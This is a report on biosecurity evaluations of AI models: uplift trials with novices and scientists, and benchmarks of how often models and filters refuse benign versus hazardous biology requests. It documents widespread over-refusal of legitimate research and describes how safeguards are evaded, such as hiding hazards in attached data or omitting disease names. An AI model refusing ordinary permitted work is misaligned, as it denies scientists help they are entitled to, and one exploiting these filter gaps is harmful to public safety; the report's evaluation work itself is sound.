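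The cheapest way to estimate how much an assistant adds to the danger of misuse is to give the model written questions and compare its score with experts' scores. In a controlled trial, some people do a written task with a model, others do it with only the internet, and graders compare the results. In a laboratory trial, the two groups work with real cells and equipment instead. Laboratory trials come closest to what an attacker would have to do, but they take so long that newer models have usually replaced the ones tested by the time the results appear.

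### Tests of what models know

The main question test in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, on which Mythos 5 and Opus 5 score far above the experts' average of 22%. Chan and colleagues report that the virologists answered questions in their own specialties, and that the best model in the original study still scored higher, at 43.8%. That model was OpenAI's o3, which beat 94% of the experts, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview.

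Anyone can run a question test on a new model within days. When models scored below experts, the results were also reasonable evidence that the models were not very dangerous. METR points out that models now beat experts on most of these tests, so the tests can no longer rule out danger. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI developers. It found that models quickly reach top scores on the published tests, and that it is unclear what this implies about real risk.

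A high score shows that a model can answer an expert's question, but a novice may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, and still has to do the lab work by hand. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* contrasts this with hacking, where a model can find a weakness and exploit it without anyone doing physical work.

### Novices answering questions with a model

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people with little biology experience could use the biology knowledge in language models. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of questions and computer tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Some had access to several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. The others had web search with its AI features turned off.

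The abstract describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups. Accuracy itself was roughly three and a half times as high with models, at just over 17% compared with about 5%. This is a large effect, but novices with models still got about five in six answers wrong.

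The effect varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | Novices with internet only | Novices with models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| DNA fragment coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Novices with models also beat experts without AI help on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison. They averaged 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22.2% for the experts. The exception was molecular biology, where the novices scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

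The long virology task is the exception. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the most important paper on the subject, and they suspect that this removed the models' advantage. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks may come from finding the right information quickly. But this evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and the models refused some requests.

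The study has other weaknesses. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tests, including the one on virology, alternating between working with models and without them, and they knew which condition they were in. Most earned an hourly wage regardless of their scores, and they could copy a decent answer from a model but had to work for one on their own. Some of the measured uplift may therefore be a difference in effort.

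Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 49.2% and the novices using them 25.3%. When novices using models said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time. An attacker this overconfident would probably make several mistakes in a long project and struggle to tell which step had failed.

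Nearly 90% of the participants with models showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards. But the safeguards dated from mid-2025, and most of the questions came from standard tests and might have been ones a narrow filter was right to allow. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much trouble the much broader filters on some models in December 2026 would cause.

### Novices planning an attack

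In some trials, people write a plan for obtaining or making a biological weapon, and experts grade it. Early trials found little evidence that language models improved the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a RAND study in which 15 teams planned attacks with or without models from the summer of 2023. The difference between the two groups was so small that chance alone would produce one at least as large about 64% of the time. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, with 100 participants, found at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant.

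Anthropic's trials in 2025 found a larger effect. Participants had up to two days to write a plan, using either the internet alone or the internet plus a Claude model without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives average scores of 25% for the internet-only group, 42% for people with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for people with Claude Opus 4. But every plan written with Opus 4 still contained at least one critical failure.

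The Opus 4 group scored 63%, which was 2.53 times the internet-only group's score. Anthropic had set 2.8 times, or a score of 70%, as the level that called for stronger safeguards. But Anthropic gives the 63% a margin of plus or minus 13 points, so the trial could not establish whether Opus 4 had reached that level. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, which was sensible given this uncertainty.

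The groups had only eight to ten people each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed such a trial for only Anthropic among seven developers. It listed none for OpenAI, whose GPT-4 trial was by then 18 months old.

A more recent trial shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a planning exercise with 20 novices. Ten used the company's Beam model and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model. A specialist checked each plan for 14 things that a workable procedure would need. The results were not statistically significant, and one participant was a large outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion, because nobody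 worked without a model. It could only test whether Beam adds anything for people who can already download Kimi K3, and it was too small to answer that question.

### Novices in the laboratory

In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures with or without Claude. Anthropic saw no uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, compared ten novices on a harmless task with bacteria. Those with a model tended to do better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Trials this small could miss even a very large effect.

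The research nonprofit Active Site ran a much bigger study, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus used in gene therapy as the stand-in. Half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off, while the other half had only the internet.

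The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The group with models was therefore 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This interval is consistent with anything from a large drop in the success rate to more than a doubling.

The smaller results mostly favoured the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session. People with models also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

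Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It is still the best available estimate of how much mid-2025 models helped novices in a laboratory. The models probably helped modestly, possibly not at all, and probably less than tripled the chance of success.

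The result surprised many specialists. Biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of people without models and 27% of people with them would complete the core tasks. But so few people completed them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Defenders of broad blocking can justify it with a far smaller effect, such as a one in 35,000 reduction in the chance of an epidemic. No trial could detect an effect that small, so a null result in 153 people doesn't rule it out.

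### Why the results on paper and in the laboratory differ

Zhang's and Hong's teams tested models from about the same time, so progress in AI does not explain the difference between their results. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not recognise bad advice. In the molecular cloning task, models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and participants with models sent in their first orders sooner but got them right no more often than those without. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

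More skilled users might have got more from the same models. For instance, two-fifths of the participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work. METR warns that such trials measure people's skill at using a model as well as the model's ability, so they may underestimate what a practised user could do. On the other hand, Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to find alone.

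Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people find hard to put into words, as a barrier to misuse. They cite a Norwegian extremist who managed difficult chemistry to build a bomb. The laboratory trials partly support them. More than half of the novices in Active Site's trial who had only the internet learned to keep cells alive, which specialists had expected to be hard without a teacher, but hardly anyone finished the core tasks. A lack of practical skill seems to be a serious barrier to some steps and a minor one to others.

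Newer models might give different results. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, according to METR, whose account comes from one of the trial's authors. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to organise. METR recommends running such trials about every six months, and wants developers to have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they are needed. By December 2026 the models in the Active Site trial were well over a year old, so its results are a better guide to older models than to Fable 5.2.

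### Uplift to trained scientists

An assistant for biosecurity experts will mostly serve people who can already work in a laboratory. There is less evidence about how much an assistant would help such people cause harm, because the published laboratory trials all used novices. METR wants researchers to start designing trials with experts now, but expects them to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit, success in new research is difficult to define, and the work itself could be dangerous.

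The written trials come mostly from Anthropic. For its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, the company asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience to write a complete procedure for making a known virus. They had 16 hours, and graders looked for 18 kinds of error that would each make the procedure fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such errors and did significantly better than six people with only the internet, but nobody produced a complete procedure.

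In Anthropic's similar trials with earlier models, people with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, and people with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. A newer model would not normally lead scientists to make more errors, so differences of this size may come from the participants or the conditions. For example, the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. Mythos Preview also wrote five procedures on its own and averaged 4.0 errors, so the biologists seem to have added little on this task.

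The benefit looks smaller for work that nobody has published before. Anthropic gave ten biologists up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological event. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered plant disease, Anthropic paired six biologists with AI experts and gave each pair 16 hours with Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs beat all three specialist pairs, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

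When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The exercises suggest that a good general biologist can now do a specialist's planning in at least one area with the model's help. But no team worked without the model, so the graders could only estimate the time saved, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory or a field.

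Anthropic also asks outside specialists to rate how much a model helps with dangerous work, on a scale from 0 to 4. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. None gave it a 4, the rating for insights that only a few of the world's experts could provide. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower.

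A model seems to be more useful to experts. Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. In OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 trial, access to the model raised accuracy more for experts (0.88 points out of 10) than for students (0.25), though neither increase was statistically significant. An assistant would probably help a virologist more than a student, both in designing a vaccine and in designing a weapon.

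Chan and colleagues add that helping a capable group a little may matter more than helping a lone amateur a lot. Suppose there are 1,000 malicious novices, each with a one in 100,000 chance of causing an epidemic, and ten malicious scientists, each with a one in 100 chance. Doubling every novice's chance would add 0.01 expected epidemics, while raising every scientist's chance by a fifth would add 0.02. These figures are invented, but they show why reassuring results with novices are not enough to decide how much to tell an expert.

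### What an attacker could use instead

Uplift also depends on what an attacker would use without the assistant. The internet-only groups in these trials could use published papers, textbooks and videos, but most of them could not ask anyone for help. Active Site, for example, blocked email and messaging and did not let participants post on forums. Honest scientists talk to colleagues all the time, so the trials may exaggerate what a model adds to their work. An attacker has good reason not to ask colleagues, who might become suspicious, so an assistant that answers follow-up questions may help an attacker more than the trials suggest.

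Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. By that standard, an answer still counts as uplift even if a free model would now give it to anyone. This is a reasonable way to track the total danger from AI, but it does not show how much safer the world is when one company blocks a question.

In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic assesses both the risk that its models add to what other companies' models already pose and the total risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. It judged both to be very low but not negligible for known biological and chemical weapons. Both measures are useful, because a developer that looked only at the added risk could excuse almost any answer by pointing to a more permissive competitor, and if every developer did this, safeguards would weaken everywhere.

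Many of an assistant's answers add little risk, because people can get similar ones from open-weight models after removing the built-in safeguards. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculates from general test scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap may be wider in some subjects. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (October 2026) found it about twice as large in cybersecurity, but neither estimate covers biology.

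Either gap is much shorter than the time since the Zhang and Hong trials. A downloadable model can probably now provide whatever uplift the mid-2025 models did. A closed assistant that refuses to explain a standard virology method therefore withholds very little from anyone willing to use an open-weight model. The refusal may still stop people who don't bother to switch, and the suspected misuse Anthropic has found on its own service suggests that some people don't.

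The case for blocking is stronger where the newest models are clearly ahead of open-weight ones, as they seem to be in open-ended research. Even there, blocking mostly delays access. If the gap stays at three months, an open-weight model as capable as Fable 5.2 will be available by about March 2027. If the gap is closer to seven months, one will be available around the end of June. Both dates are before the new US rules on DNA screening take full effect in October.

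## How well models separate legitimate requests from dangerous ones

A block that only delays an attacker is easier to defend if it rarely stops legitimate users. How often it stops them depends on how well the safeguard can distinguish their requests from dangerous ones. People who favour narrower filters tend to think a better safeguard could sort most requests using what the user writes and attaches. Those who favour verified access reply that a vaccine designer and an attacker can send the same text.

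Three research teams published benchmarks in 2026 that help test these views. Each includes requests that models should answer and others they should refuse. The teams disagree about which requests belong in which group, which partly explains why their results differ.

### Why a single refusal rate misleads

A model could refuse every dangerous request by refusing everything, so *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compares how models respond to similar requests that differ in risk. It contains 141 requests in 47 matched sets of three. The requests in each set involve almost the same computing task, usually designing or analysing a protein, but for different proteins. In the benign version, the protein comes from the human body. In the borderline version, it comes from an organism that needs a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority.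 In the dual-use version, it is a toxin or comes from one of the most dangerous or tightly regulated organisms.

Weidener and colleagues put each request to 19 models five times and had other AI models judge the replies. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. For each model, they subtracted the refusal rate on benign requests from the rate on dual-use ones, a measure called Youden's J. The score is 1 if a model refuses all the dual-use requests and none of the benign ones, and 0 if it refuses both kinds at the same rate.

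| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | All refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 |
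| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate of these models, but it barely distinguished a human protein from a regulated toxin. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often and had the highest J of all 19 models.

Claude Opus 4.7 was stricter than Opus 4.6 but no safer on this test. It consistently refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 had answered, of which 21 were benign and two were borderline. Opus 4.6 already refused all the dual-use requests, so Opus 4.7 could not refuse more of them.

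J also has a weakness. It counts every refusal of a dual-use request as correct, so a model that helped with all of these requests would score close to zero. Yet the requests describe legitimate research, and many of the people who would send them are looking for treatments. For example, nine of the 47 bundles ask for binders, and a protein that attaches to a toxin may be the start of an antidote.

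Weidener and colleagues therefore added 15 requests that explicitly aim at harm and have no defensive purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused these 96% of the time, and its J rises from 0.13 to 0.92 when they replace the dual-use requests in the calculation. Whether Gemini has good judgement thus depends largely on the policy question of whether a scientist studying a regulated toxin should get help. The same argument does not apply to Mistral Large 3, which refused only one of 75 attempts to get help with the explicitly harmful requests.

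The live leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, uses this second version of J and includes some later models. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 57% of benign requests there, fewer than Opus 4.7 but more than Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because two of the three judges had changed by then.

Counting only refusals also misses partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview partly answered 64% of the dual-use requests, and nine of the 18 frontier models in the study often did something similar. OpenAI argues that yes-or-no refusals are a poor fit for biology, because a model can often answer safely at a general level. But a partial answer can also be a full method with a warning. Weidener and colleagues did not grade the content of the partial answers, so nobody knows how many were of each kind.

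### Questions sorted by how much harm the answer could do

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, divide biology by the danger of the information itself. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. The prompts fall into three sets:

- 249 prompts ask for the highest-risk information, which the researchers think models should refuse to give to almost anyone.
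- 149 prompts concern dual-use research. Models should refuse these for the general public but answer them for verified scientists.
- 144 prompts are harmless, though many of them come close to dangerous subjects. Models should always answer these.

The researchers ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. They scored the models as tools available to the general public, so refusing a prompt from either of the first two sets counted as correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate on those prompts, 96.4%, and the lowest rate was 5.6%. The best open-weight model, GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1%.

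Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were the Claude models that had been best at refusing the dangerous ones. Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts and Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, while most of the other strict Claude models answered between 86% and 90%. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the dangerous ones, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

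SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that refusing legitimate science is a minority problem, and that the wrongly refused prompts are mostly about subjects close to dangerous ones. This is good news for the public but less comforting for biosecurity experts, because those subjects include virology, biosafety and the study of bioweapons. The harmless prompts also tend to be shorter and more conceptual than the dangerous ones, so a model could partly sort them by style. A score of 99% is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a long, technical question from a vaccine laboratory.

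The failures on dangerous prompts were also uneven across themes. For each of the four strictest models, more than 40% of the dangerous prompts it answered came from a single theme, which the researchers keep confidential. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme. A model can therefore score 95% overall even though its safeguard hardly works on one subject.

In July, Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models that they had first tested in May. Three of them had changed a lot:

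| Model | Dangerous prompts refused in May | Dangerous prompts refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

All four models still answered about as many harmless prompts as before. Gemini's improvement is the most encouraging result in the study because it also refused far more dangerous prompts. Developers can therefore sometimes get a model to refuse more dangerous prompts without refusing many more harmless ones, at least when they start from a weak safeguard. Opus 4.8 has much less room for that kind of improvement.

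BioTIER is also limited to single questions in English, with no follow-up and no attempts to trick the model. It counts any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, even if the answer is wrong and would mislead an attacker. Sentinel Bio, Coefficient Giving and several AI companies funded the work. Marshall and colleagues state that the funders had no part in designing the test or analysing the results.

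### The same model on two benchmarks

Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything in RefusalBench, including 91.5% of the benign requests. But it refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts in BioTIER and answered at least about 98% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.5 also refused more than half of the benign requests in RefusalBench but almost none of the harmless prompts in BioTIER.

The type of request probably explains some of this. Most RefusalBench prompts are requests for help designing something, while many of BioTIER's harmless prompts are requests for an explanation. The results may also differ because Weidener and colleagues reached many of the models through intermediary services, which can apply their own filters. The teams also tested on different days, and the July results show how much can change within weeks.

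A biosecurity team choosing an assistant should therefore give little weight to where the assistant ranks on either list. The team would learn more by trying 50 of its own recent requests through the service it plans to use, and repeating them a few months later.

### Hazards hidden in the data

In both of those benchmarks, the danger is mostly easy to see. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find a danger that the user had concealed. Fourteen specialists wrote its 107 tasks. The 61 routine tasks come from published research, so a working biologist might need them. The other 46 are fictional and worded like ordinary requests, and the hazard becomes clear only when the agent analyses the attached data.

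The team tested 16 configurations, each pairing a model with software that gives it tools, and ran every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on tasks with a concealed hazard. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than those with a concealed hazard. The Claude Opus models refused the most in both groups.

The test's design makes it likely that safeguards will stop scientists more often than attackers, so this result may not hold in real use. The specialists wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid alarming words, while the routine tasks contain many of them. Real attackers may be less careful with their wording. The routine tasks are not all harmless either, and Wintermute and colleagues say that a developer could reasonably refuse some of them.

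Configurations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that both kinds of refusal respond to the wording of the request. The correlation would be about as high if some developers simply set stricter filters than others, so it is weak evidence about what triggers a particular block.

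In a second version of the test, the agent had to decide whether someone should accept the task and give a reason. A refusal counted as correct only if the reason matched one chosen by a human reviewer. This measures understanding better, because an agent can refuse a hazardous task without noticing the hazard. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks in this version, compared with 13% when they were simply asked to do the tasks. The improvement is small, and the developers' filters blocked so many attempts that the researchers call the estimates preliminary.

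LatchBio, which ran the tests with the company American Wetware, has a commercial interest in showing that current safeguards work badly, because this helps to sell the services it offers AI developers through *Latch Biosecurity*: safety audits, adversarial testing and automated identity checks on their users. The *Latch Biosecurity* launch post also criticises "refusal-first" behaviour for disrupting legitimate work. Outsiders can examine only two of the 107 tasks, because the team restricts access to the rest. The restriction is sensible for a set of concealed biological hazards, but readers have to trust the team's choice of tasks.

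### Whether the model or a filter refuses

When a request fails, the user often cannot tell whether the model or a filter stopped it. In BioSecBench-Refusal, filters caused most refusals. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, and the model declined another 4%.

RefusalBench supports the same conclusion for Anthropic. Anthropic's models refused 2,223 times, and in all but five cases the judges recorded the same reason, a reference to safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think this reflects a small number of standard refusal messages. They also estimate that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high with Anthropic's models as with the others (95% confidence interval roughly 6 to 78). That estimate covers Anthropic's whole service, including its filters, so it can't be used to determine how cautious the underlying model is.

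Developers can change a filter more quickly than a model, so they can fix a bad refusal sooner if it comes from a filter. Google apparently added a filter to Gemini 3.1 Pro between May and July. In May, none of its refusals on the dangerous prompts came from a filter, and in July nearly all of them did. All three teams finished testing before Anthropic narrowed the biology filter on Fable 5 in August, so their results do not reflect that change.

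A filter that reads only the opening request cannot detect a hazard that takes several steps of analysis to uncover. An agent could detect it, but only if the filter lets the agent start. The filter may therefore block a scientist's routine task because of its wording, yet pass a disguised dangerous request to a model that isn't checking for hazards.

SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. The model usually recognised high-risk questions and switched to general advice, but some of its refusals still contained part of the answer. In one computer-based task, it fully or partly refused 23% of the time, but even then it typically submitted a partly correct answer. An output filter might have caught those answers.

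### Why disease names trigger blocks

AI companies rarely let outsiders test their filters separately from their models. Anyone can download an open filter, however, and LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* compares six of them on 73 tasks from its benchmark. Of these, 33 conceal a hazard and 40 are legitimate. The results for four of the filters show how badly they separated the two groups:

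| Filter | Concealed hazards caught | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, strictest setting | 24% | More than 50% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

In this table, only Llama Guard 4 flagged a larger share of the hazards than of the legitimate tasks. The other three would have done about as well or better by flagging tasks at random. Shieldstral, from the French developer Mistral, gives each request a danger score and lets the customer choose the threshold for flagging. No threshold would have worked well, because a randomly chosen hazard scored higher than a randomly chosen legitimate task only 41% of the time.

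The filters most often blocked legitimate tasks that named a familiar disease or microbe. Five of the six filters blocked tasks involving *Salmonella*, malaria and meningitis, and four blocked work on a diagnostic test for Ebola. Five also blocked a task about multiple sclerosis, which isn't an infection.

LatchBio suspects that the filters learned these associations from ordinary text, where disease names often appear near words about outbreaks and death. That would explain why a name raises the score even when the task is defensive. Disease names are a bad signal in biosecurity because most people who write about Ebola are trying to stop it, and an attacker who knows about the filter can leave the name out.

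The filters often flagged requests for absurd reasons. One labelled a malaria-control project as sexual content, and another classed the Ebola test as misuse of a code tool. Llama Guard 4 applied its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times to legitimate research and three times to concealed hazards. It caught most of the hazards under the code category, apparently because the requests came with scripts or data files. A filter that catches a hazard because of the attached files could easily miss the same hazard in another format.

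Reasoning helped less than one might hope. The filter gpt-oss-safeguard, which writes out its reasoning, judged the request legitimate in 84% of its attempts at the concealed hazards. It had no tools to analyse the data, so it mostly relied on the user's description. It made the opposite mistake with the malaria project, recognising that the work was defensive but deciding that such a specific design would help an attacker too much.

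These results may not apply to the filters used by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which LatchBio could not isolate. Most of the open filters cover many kinds of harmful content and have no special training in biology. LatchBio also had to paste long data files into the text, and in response one of the smaller filters printed the same phrase repeatedly.

Anthropic's models seem to react to more than names. In RefusalBench, they refused 84% of requests to design enzymes and 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure, even when both concerned ordinary human proteins. Weidener and colleagues think the safeguards depend on how directly someone could use the result to cause harm. That is a more sensible reason to refuse than the name of a disease, though it is hard to see what danger justified refusing so many requests to design human enzymes.

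### A model that examines the task

LatchBio later found that xAI's Grok 4.6 did much better. It was the only model LatchBio had tested that scored above 50% both at refusing concealed hazards and at answering routine tasks, and it did so with every set of tools LatchBio tried. Nearly all the refusals came from the model itself.

Grok compared the attached data with what the user claimed to be doing. Its decision also depended on what the work would produce. For example, Grok would help neutralise a toxin but not redesign one. xAI similarly describes the model refusing after finding that the files didn't match the stated purpose. LatchBio reports no wrongful refusals on its other biology tests, where Grok scored about as well as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

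This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can extract more information from a request by analysing it than by reacting to its vocabulary. But the 50% threshold is low. A model could pass it and still help with nearly half of the concealed hazards, which would be alarming if attackers had unlimited attempts. The benchmark also comes from a company that sells safety testing to AI developers, and no other team has published a test of Grok 4.6 on concealed hazards.

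An earlier version of Grok 4.6 had done significantly worse under the same name. An institution that approved the model after one test would have no obvious way to know that its behaviour had changed. Grok 4.6 improved, but two of the four models in BioTIER's repeat test got worse.

### How many flagged requests are dangerous

Even a filter far better than any in LatchBio's test would produce mostly false alarms, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000,000 biology requests are dangerous, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

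The filter flags 95 dangerous requests and 49,995 legitimate ones, so only 0.19% of the 50,090 flagged requests are dangerous. Cutting the error rate on legitimate requests from 5% to 0.5% would help scientists a lot, but only about 1.9% of the roughly 5,095 requests still flagged would be dangerous. For half the flagged requests to be dangerous, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in every 10,500 legitimate requests.

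The current benchmarks are much too small to confirm an error rate that low. BioTIER has 144 harmless prompts, and a model that answered them all could still wrongly refuse about 2% of similar requests. The prompts are also not a random sample of what people ask. A developer could get a better estimate by having biologists review a random sample of its users' conversations, both flagged and unflagged, but privacy rules and the cost of experts would limit how many they could read.

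Flags can be useful even when nearly all of them are wrong. In the first example, the filter lets through 949,910 requests, and only five of them are dangerous. Flags are therefore suited to triggering easy, reversible steps, such as a second check by a stronger model. A single flag doesn't justify closing an account or reporting someone, because the person is almost certainly innocent.

Weak filters help much less. If Llama Guard 4 performed on this traffic as it did on LatchBio's tasks, about one flagged request in 7,200 would be dangerous, compared with one request in 10,000 before filtering. It would also flag more than half of legitimate biology requests. Its real performance would probably be better, because everyday requests are mostly easier to judge than LatchBio's tasks.

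### What the content of a request can settle

A model can usually identify clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests from their text alone. Grok 4.20 refused all 15 explicitly harmful requests in RefusalBench every time, but only 3% of the benign ones. Most models in BioTIER answered nearly every harmless question. Developers whose models still fail on either kind of request cannot blame the dual-use problem, because competitors' models sort them better.

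Attached data can settle some harder cases. If a user describes a harmless protein but the file contains a dangerous one, an agent that checks the file can find the mismatch without knowing anything about the user. This is a good reason for developers to let models analyse a request before a filter can block it, provided that something else checks the answer before the user sees it.

BioTIER's rules require a model to refuse its 149 dual-use prompts when they come from the public and answer them when they come from a verified scientist. A safeguard based only on a prompt's text can't distinguish between these users, so it will give one of them the wrong response however well it classifies prompts.

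Better analysis can help a developer estimate how much harm an answer might do and how specific the request is, but it doesn't determine how much risk to accept in exchange for useful research. Wintermute and colleagues argue that the acceptable risk should depend on where the developer offers the model, with stricter rules for a public chatbot than for a service limited to verified life scientists. The same model could then refuse a virology question in the public chatbot and answer it in the limited service, but only if that service verifies its users reliably.

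## Whether knowing the user settles the matter

Verifying users shows who is asking a virology question and where they work, but it may not show what they want the answer for. In September 2026 Anthropic published details of five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. The company learned a fair amount about these users but could not tell whether any of them meant harm.

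### The five cases

Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries. In every case, someone had bypassed the rules that limit Claude to certain regions, so the users were in breach regardless of the biology.

| Research | Help from Claude | What raised concern | What the biology filter did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-of-function work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Requests for help with a grant application, later editing | The aim of the work, and a plan to do it at a military institute | Blocked the grant requests but not the later editing |
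| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Weeks of planning, data analysis and editing | A possible increase in pandemic potential, and signs that the group already had such viruses | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, resist the immune system | A complete grant application in about an hour | Planned work with live viruses at a state-linked laboratory, and a hidden user | Did not intervene |
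| Venom molecules as possible painkillers and antidepressants | A catalogue of molecules and software to improve them | Some molecules could also paralyse, and the state supported the work | Mostly did not intervene |
| Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | Design work and quarterly progress reports | A request to keep the descriptions vague | Mostly did not intervene |

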